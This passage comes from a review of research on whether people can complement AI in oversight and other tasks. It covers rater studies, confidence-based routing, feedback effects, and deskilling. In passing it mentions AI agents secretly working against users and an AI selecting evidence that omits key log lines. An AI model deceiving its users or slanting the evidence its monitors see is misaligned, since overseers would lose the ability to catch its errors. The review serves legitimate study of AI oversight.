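*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of tasks that are closer to actual oversight. Raters judged, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, and which of two replies a user had preferred. The 3,957 items came from eight sources, and 416 people gave 35,613 judgements. The researchers compared the majority judgement of three people with the judgements of two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

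People got 62.5% of the items right and Sonnet got 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%, so an oracle that always chose the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. People also added more than a second AI would have. On the items held back for testing, an oracle choosing between Sonnet and Gemini would have scored 74.9%, compared with 78% to 79% for one choosing between people and either model.

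In one set of robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet caught only two that people missed. But people were also too cautious, refusing 15 safe tasks that Sonnet correctly accepted. Sonnet refused only one safe task that people accepted.

These results overstate how much people could add to AI checking in general. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a model scored below 70% in an initial screening. They rejected other tasks because models already did them almost perfectly. On one of these, finding hidden backdoors in code, the model scored 95.8%.

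### Help made people agree with the AI's mistakes

Shi and colleagues tested improved versions of both kinds of help. In the first, people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a reason. The answers were in random order and had no confidence scores, so that people would be less tempted to accept the AI's top answer. In the second, Gemini split the task into subtasks, explained how each related to the overall question and left the uncertain ones to the person.

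| Help | Accuracy on all items | On items the AI got wrong | On items the AI got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

The overall scores hardly moved, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of all items. Unaided people got 36.7% of those right, which is where the 12.7% comes from. With the three answers, they corrected only

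0.347 × 0.206 ≈ 7.1%

of all items. An oracle choosing between Sonnet and these people would therefore gain about 7 points over Sonnet, instead of nearly 13. For oversight, this loss matters more than the small change in average accuracy, because a rater who makes the same mistakes as the AI can't correct it.

Offering alternatives did little to protect people from Sonnet's mistakes. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in judging deception, and 16% in judging which reply a user had preferred. They couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's favourite, so perhaps the reasons Sonnet gave for it were more persuasive.

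When the work was split into subtasks, people often had little left to do. On a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers, and in 86.5% of sessions it left no subtask open. People therefore mostly reviewed its work rather than contributing the parts it couldn't do.

One of the paper's examples shows how this can go wrong. A user had asked whether music can have bad effects on hormones, and raters had to say which of two very similar replies the user had preferred. One reply ended with a question about a film the user had watched, and all three unaided raters correctly chose it. In its subtasks, Gemini found no mention of a film in the user's question, judged the reference irrelevant or made up, and recommended the other reply. All three raters who saw this followed the recommendation.

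Gemini was right that the question did not mention a film, but the film had presumably come up earlier in the conversation, which neither Gemini nor the raters had access to. The case therefore partly reflects a flaw in the test, and the researchers chose it to illustrate a failure. It still shows how a neat series of small steps can lead people to abandon a correct judgement.

Shi and colleagues compared people with and without help in separate studies, and can't show that they assigned people to the conditions at random. Some groups were also very small. For example, 11 people judged all the robot plans without help, while 43 judged them with subtasks. Differences between the groups could explain part of the result, so the comparison does not establish the effect of the help.

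It would be harder to explain the whole pattern by supposing that the people with help were less able raters. Less able raters would normally do worse on all kinds of items, but these people did worse where the AI was wrong and better where it was right, as one would expect if they were following it.

Some of the harm may also come from these particular assistants. Neither could search the web, but on two of the tests, the researchers used comparison scores from versions of the models that could. On one of these tests, a set of factual questions, accuracy fell by 26.3 points when people saw Sonnet's three answers. But both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently.

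Shi and colleagues also describe two errors that distorted their early results. On one test, they had about seven unaided ratings per question but only three with help, which made the unaided majority look better than it was. On another, their software discarded a quarter of the unaided ratings because people had typed valid answers in an unexpected format, which made subtask help look better than it was. They corrected both errors before calculating the final figures.

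### Routing still could not find the right items

Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tests, confidence measures and pairings of people with AI. For each one, they picked the routing rule that scored best on the test items and compared it with the people or the AI alone, whichever did better on that test. The routed answers scored 0.3 points lower on average, even though picking the rule after seeing the results favours routing.

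The result looks slightly better when all the test items are combined. The best rule for routing items between unaided people and Sonnet scored 68.0%, one point above Sonnet alone. But perfect routing would have scored 79.1%, so the rule achieved less than a tenth of the possible gain.

The researchers asked each model the same question five times and treated agreement between its answers as confidence. This measure can't identify a mistake that the AI makes every time. In 39 cases involving unsafe robot tasks, people were right but all five of Sonnet's answers were wrong, so using this measure meant keeping the AI's wrong answer. People's agreement with each other was also a poor guide, with an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.73 for Sonnet's reported confidence.

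They then tried measuring confidence from a model's internal activity. Developers can do this with their own models, but outsiders usually can't, so the researchers used a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B. None of these methods consistently beat the better of the person and the model.

Another idea was to route questions by type. Xu and colleagues had noticed, for example, that people were good at simple web searches and at spotting social manipulation, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats. Shi and colleagues wrote these patterns into instructions for a language model, which read each question and chose whether a person or the AI should answer it. Across the eight tests, this method scored on average about one point lower than always using the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Patterns found on one set of tasks may not apply to another.

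### Why fact-checking was different

The next table compares routing with unaided people in the three studies. The figures for the two later studies come from test items the researchers did not use to set their rules.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Fact-checking sentences | Eight varied tests | Eight safety-related tests |
| Majority of people | 80.6% | 49.9% | 64.6% |
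| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 67.0% (Sonnet) |
| Best routing | 89.3% | 69.3% | 68.0% |
| Separate items for setting the rules | No | Yes | Yes |
| Help tested | Evidence, with or without verdicts | Two answers, or subtasks | Three answers, or subtasks |

People and AI were closest in ability in the third study, so closeness alone can't explain the first study's better result. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers chose their thresholds. Jain and colleagues might have found a smaller gain if they had used separate sentences to choose their thresholds. But three other differences probably matter more.

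Fact-checking suits people because a layperson can look up a claim, such as whether a nutrient feeds algae, and judge it from a short quotation without knowing the subject. She can't settle a graduate-level physics problem this way, or find out whether an AI agent is secretly working against its user. Fact-checking was also a single task, so one confidence threshold could work for all of it. In the later studies, the same level of confidence could mean different things on different tests. For example, when Sonnet's five answers were divided, people did better than Sonnet on cultural knowledge but worse on reasoning puzzles.

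The AI's confidence was also more informative in the first study, where its accuracy rose steadily with its confidence. People's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences that were hard for the AI. In Xu and colleagues' study, people did no better than the AI overall on the low-confidence items, and on deception the model's confidence did not indicate whether it was right. In Shi and colleagues' study, people could have corrected many mistakes, but the available confidence measures did not flag most of them.

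The studies also differed in the kind of help they gave. In the first study, the only help that clearly worked was showing people evidence without telling them what to conclude. Both later studies showed people candidate answers or had the model fill in parts of the task. Neither tested evidence-only help, so their results do not contradict the earlier finding. They suggest that listing several answers or breaking up the question is not enough to keep people's judgement independent.

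Evidence-only help may be harder to provide when people are checking for deception than when they are checking facts. A quotation from a reliable website can settle a factual claim. The evidence about an agent's behaviour might be three lines in a log of several thousand, and the AI that selects the lines could leave out important ones. Shi and colleagues suggest trying evidence-only help, or having people decide before they see any advice, on answers that the AI gets wrong with high confidence, which routing by confidence would never send to a person.

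## What skills does working with AI require, and can they be taught?

Being good at a task does not make someone equally good at doing it with AI. The person also has to divide up the work, give the model the necessary information, notice when it is probably wrong and judge their own answers accurately. People may learn some of these skills if they find out afterwards which answers were right, but few experiments have tried to teach them. Letting AI do the work can also keep people from learning the skills they need to check that work.

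### Splitting up the work

Kasparov believed that a good process could beat stronger players and computers, and dividing a task well is part of a good process. *ChatGPT* (2026), a small study of programmers who had to change unfamiliar code, describes two contrasting approaches. One programmer planned carefully, broke the task down and worked through it step by step with the AI, which took 38 prompts and went very well. Another left most of the code writing to the AI, used fewer prompts and didn't complete the task. This comparison can't show that planning made the difference, because it covers only two people and better programmers may also plan more.

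People seem to do less of this planning when they use AI. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) asked developers to rate 26 activities and experiences with and without AI. With AI, they reported breaking problems into smaller parts less and stepping through code with a debugger less. They also felt less in control of the design and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported almost no change in how much they found and fixed bugs. The survey recorded developers' impressions and did not observe their work, and breaking problems down less is no loss if the AI does it well.

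### Is working with AI a separate ability?

The best evidence that it is comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025), which analysed the answers of 667 people, apparently from the same *ChatBench* data that Kong and colleagues used. Each person answered some questions alone and others with help from either GPT-4o or Llama.

A raw score with AI is hard to interpret, because someone may do well simply by knowing the subject or getting easy questions. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. In a simplified version, the chance p that a person answers correctly satisfies

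log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b when she works alone, and

log(p / (1 − p)) = κ − b when she works with the AI.

Here θ is her ability alone, κ is her ability with the AI, and b is the difficulty of the question. Researchers can estimate b because many people answer each question, and they can estimate θ and κ separately because each person works both alone and with the AI.

Suppose two people both have a θ of 0.4, so each gets 60% of average questions (b = 0) right alone. With the AI, one has a κ of 2.2 and gets 90% right, while the other has a κ of 1.1 and gets 75% right. If the second person gets harder questions (b = 1), his score with the AI drops to about 52%, but his estimated κ stays the same because the model accounts for question difficulty. Because each person answers only a few questions, the Bayesian form also pulls extreme estimates towards the average, so that a short lucky streak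 isn't mistaken for exceptional skill.

Riedl and Weidmann found that the ability to work with AI (κ) is separate from the ability to work alone (θ). If AI gave everyone the same boost, κ would just be θ plus a constant. Instead, people who did poorly alone gained the most from AI, although those who did best alone still did best with it.

They also found that κ depends partly on theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or wants. People with more of it did better when working with AI, but not when working alone. Each person's use of it also varied from moment to moment, and the AI gave better answers when the person took more account of its perspective. Comparing people with themselves rules out stable differences such as education as the explanation, but people may also write more thoughtful prompts about questions they already understand.

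Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?* calls this skill empathy, but its examples are more mundane. Some participants asked the chatbot to help them answer "this question" without telling it what the question was. Remembering that the model can't see the user's screen is useful, but it takes very little empathy. Other participants said they were bad at maths and wanted an explanation fit for a 12-year-old.

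A high κ may also partly reflect a willingness to copy a good model. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that comparing people with and without AI cannot distinguish combining knowledge from substituting one source for the other. They would reserve "synergy" for information available only from both sources together. For example, a doctor may know that a patient takes a certain supplement, and a model may supply the fact that the supplement distorts a blood test. Recognizing that the test result is misleading requires both facts. Someone who scores well by accepting everything GPT-4o writes contributes no synergy in this sense.

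It's unclear from the data whether these teams achieved complementarity either. People scored about 56% alone. GPT-4o raised their scores by 29 percentage points, to roughly 85%, and Llama raised them by 23, to roughly 79%. Northeastern University reports that the models alone scored 71% and 39%, so each team would have outperformed both the person and the AI working alone. But Kong and colleagues reported much higher scores for the models, which would mean the GPT-4o team did worse than GPT-4o alone. One possible explanation for the difference is that a model does much worse when it has to answer with a single letter than when it can write out its reasoning.

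### Checking at a reasonable cost

Checking everything an AI produces can take longer than doing the work by hand, so a person has to decide what to check and for how long. Let p be the chance that a piece of work contains a serious error, d the chance that a check finds it, and L the time an undetected error would cost later. On average, a check saves time if it takes less than

p × d × L.

Suppose 5% of an AI's code changes contain an error that would take three hours to repair later, and a programmer's check finds 60% of these errors. Checking is then worth up to 0.05 × 0.6 × 180 = 5.4 minutes of her time per change. If she understands the code less well and finds only 30% of the errors, checking is worth at most 2.7 minutes, and most errors still get through. When an error could kill a patient or delete a database, the potential loss is so large that even a slow check is worthwhile.

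Programmers who let an agent write their code seem to understand it less well. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe in 50 minutes. They randomly gave each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so students with the chatbot had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, the students answered 12 questions about their code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed.

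The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. The agent had shown them each edit for approval and summarised its work, but this evidently did not help them understand the code as well as writing it would have. Students who pasted text straight into their prompts or accepted edits automatically tended to understand least, though less interested students may be more likely to do either.

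### Knowing who is more likely to be right

Overestimating your own ability can be enough to lose the benefit of a more accurate AI. Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right, while the AI gets 75 right, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 45 questions, of which the AI is right on 30 and the person on 15. If she knew this, she would side with the AI and score 75. But if she believes she is right 80% of the time, she will expect to be right in 20 disagreements and wrong in 15, so she will keep her own answers and score 60. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), Gaole He, Lucie Kuiper and Ujwal Gadiraju call this kind of mistake an illusion of competence and argue that it can hinder appropriate reliance on AI.

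AI can also make it harder for people to judge their own ability, because the finished work reflects the AI's ability as well as theirs. Among the students with a chatbot, those who knew more about web development wrote more accurate code. Among those with an agent, novices understood their code less than experts did, but it was just as accurate, so a teacher or employer who saw only the code could not have told the two groups apart.

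The students were partly aware of the agent's effect on them. Those who used it reported understanding their code less well, but they still preferred it because it was quick and easy. Speed may be harder to judge than understanding, since the developers in METR's study thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

A person also needs to know when the AI is likely to be wrong, and its published test scores don't help much with that. In the 7,336 conversations that *ChatBench* collected, a model's accuracy alone did not predict how accurate people would be when using it. Professionals also struggle to spot an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites experiments in which people reading scans were much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer.

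### Does feedback make better teams?

People might learn to judge both themselves and the AI if they found out the right answer after each case. Julian Berger and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. Their paper, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (first released in December 2025 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026), recorded whether participants had received feedback, practice and other chances to learn. Typically, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session with no practice and never learned which answers were right. Only ten papers included any feedback.

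Berger and colleagues then compared the results with and without feedback in a Bayesian meta-regression. This method fits many statistical models, which differ in whether they include an effect of feedback and whether they include publication bias, and averages them, giving more weight to those that explain the data better. As before, a positive g means the team did better than its better member.

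| | Comparisons | Average g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

Overall, the evidence that feedback matters is weak, with the data only 2.4 times as likely under models where it matters as under models where it doesn't. Among experiments where the AI explained its answers, the ratio is 21, which is strong evidence that feedback makes a difference. It made no clear difference where the AI gave no explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from the outcomes whether to believe them. This is plausible and could explain why explanations made no difference in the original analysis. But all 24 comparisons that combined explanations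 with feedback come from four papers, and their credible interval includes zero.

Comparing different studies also can't show that feedback caused the better results, because researchers who provide feedback may design their experiments differently in other ways. Suppose feedback has no effect at all, but teams average +0.2 on tasks where the person and the AI are about equally good and −0.4 on tasks where the AI is far ahead. If 80% of the experiments with feedback use evenly matched tasks, their average is

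0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = +0.08.

If only 40% of the experiments without feedback do so, their average is

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.16.

Feedback would then appear to improve results by 0.24 even if it had no effect. To check for this, Berger and colleagues added each of the features from the original meta-analysis to their model, and the results pointed in the same direction all 12 times. This makes the known features less likely explanations, but the experiments could still differ in ways that nobody recorded. An experiment that gave feedback to a randomly chosen half of its participants would settle whether feedback caused the improvement, but none of the 74 papers contains one.

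Some further evidence comes from three datasets that recorded each decision over time. Participants learned to side more often with an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. Many jobs provide no such signals, or only late ones. A radiologist may wait months to find out whether a shadow was a tumour, and someone checking an AI for deception may never learn whether their judgement was right. As idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) notes, it is also unclear how far the findings apply to language models, since most of the older experiments used other kinds of AI.

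### Can a course teach it?

Giving professionals access to a model does not teach them to use it well. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Training may not be enough either. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice from a model misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. Finding out whether the training helped would require giving the same bad advice to untrained physicians. But the result does show that knowing models make mistakes doesn't protect a doctor from a particular mistake that looks convincing. The warning labels in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study failed in much the same way.

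None of these experiments trained people with one model and then tested them with another, so we don't know whether such skills carry over to a new model. Knowing how to give a model the background it needs, or how to split a task into parts one can check, will probably stay useful for a long time. But a programmer who has learned that a model invents function names has to learn what to check for again when the next version stops doing that and makes subtler mistakes. Dagh Nielsen's detailed knowledge of the chess engine Rybka would have been much less useful with a different engine. If feedback does help, people will need it continually rather than in a single course.

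### Learning a skill while AI does the work

A person who relies on AI might lose a skill or never acquire it. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* calls the first problem deskilling, which affects experts who stop practising, and the second never-skilling, which affects novices.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the main experiment on novices. The two researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the other half had none. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

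Anthropic reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, although a chart in the same summary shows about 65% for the group without AI. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Those with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. They saved so little time partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing prompts. The engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned to fix errors.

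How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
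| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept having it find or fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the engineers without AI, while the other 12 averaged 33%. So the engineers who learned well with AI used it to understand what they were doing. However, the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach. Someone curious about a new library may both ask more questions and remember more of the answers.

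The quiz also came right after the task, so it is unclear how much of the difference would last. But the assistant was a GPT-4o chatbot, according to Engineer's Codex, and today's agents leave the programmer even less to do.

Evidence from other settings is similar but harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. Those who requested help did worse once it was gone, and people requested it more when it cost them less. But the people who requested help might have struggled anyway.

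*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. It looked for signs in their practice records that AI was doing the work for them. Ordinary users with stronger signs of this improved more slowly, but the same was not true of users who had qualified for major competitions. Among newer users who reached one leading competition, those whose practice had shifted further towards this pattern did better without AI. The suggested explanation is that qualifying rounds screen out people who use AI instead of practising and let through those who use it to practise more. People with the same pattern of use can therefore learn very different amounts, and a test without AI is needed to tell them apart.

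### Do experts lose skills they already had?

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy. A doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while software marks suspicious spots on the screen. In a randomised trial that Sánchez cites, this software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that experienced doctors performed without the software before and after their clinics began to use it routinely. The share of these unaided examinations that found an adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the study was observational, so the patients, the workload or something else may also have changed between the two periods. Sánchez treats the result as a reason for further research rather than as an established effect.

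*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a rougher measure than adenoma detection because it relies on the doctor's estimate of size.

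| | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the only change clearly larger than chance was the rise among less experienced doctors while they had the software. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors also gained more than a year of practice during the study, which could have hidden some harm from the software.

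Another difference between the two studies is that Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the software was gone, whereas Budzyń and colleagues looked at unaided examinations by doctors who were still using it with other patients. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. They also mention an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the screen less when they had such software. If doctors carry that habit into unaided examinations, they will miss more adenomas even though they can still recognise them. A temporary loss would still matter if the software suddenly failed, because doctors would be least prepared then.

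Doctors may even benefit from learning endoscopy with computer-aided detection from the start. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with the software later performed better on quality measures than those who trained without it. But this retrospective study compared only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result.

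### Can people check work they no longer practise?

Whether someone without the skill to do a task can catch an AI's mistake depends on whether the mistake is visible in what the AI produces. When the software marks a harmless fold as a polyp, the doctor can look at that spot and dismiss it, even if she is out of practice at searching. When the software misses a polyp, there is no mark to check, so she has to find the polyp herself, which is the skill that Budzyń and colleagues measured. Similarly, a layperson can check a quotation but will not notice that an important study is missing from a review.

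Programmers can also check some things about code without understanding it, for example by running it on cases where they know the right result. But they need some idea of what could go wrong to choose those cases, and they have to find a fault before they can repair it. The poor debugging scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment are therefore more worrying than if the engineers had only forgotten how to write certain commands.

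Balepur and colleagues tested a related ability by having the students add features to their games without an agent. The students who had used the agent first did slightly better because they started from better code. But among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. The researchers conclude that poor understanding had made the code harder to extend. This comparison is less reliable than the one between randomly assigned groups, because a student who writes good code by hand is probably a stronger programmer than one who gets equally good code from an agent. The researchers took into account scores on a background knowledge quiz, but this can only partly correct for that difference.

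Employers could have people do some work without AI to stay in practice, but there is little evidence on how much would be enough. The doctors in Budzyń and colleagues' study were still doing some examinations without the software when their detection rate fell. Sánchez recommends measuring how clinicians perform both with and without AI, which would at least show a hospital whether its doctors can still find what the software misses. Most organisations measure only work done with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the same point about the whole economy, where records of AI use show how people apply their existing skills but show little about whether they are learning new ones.
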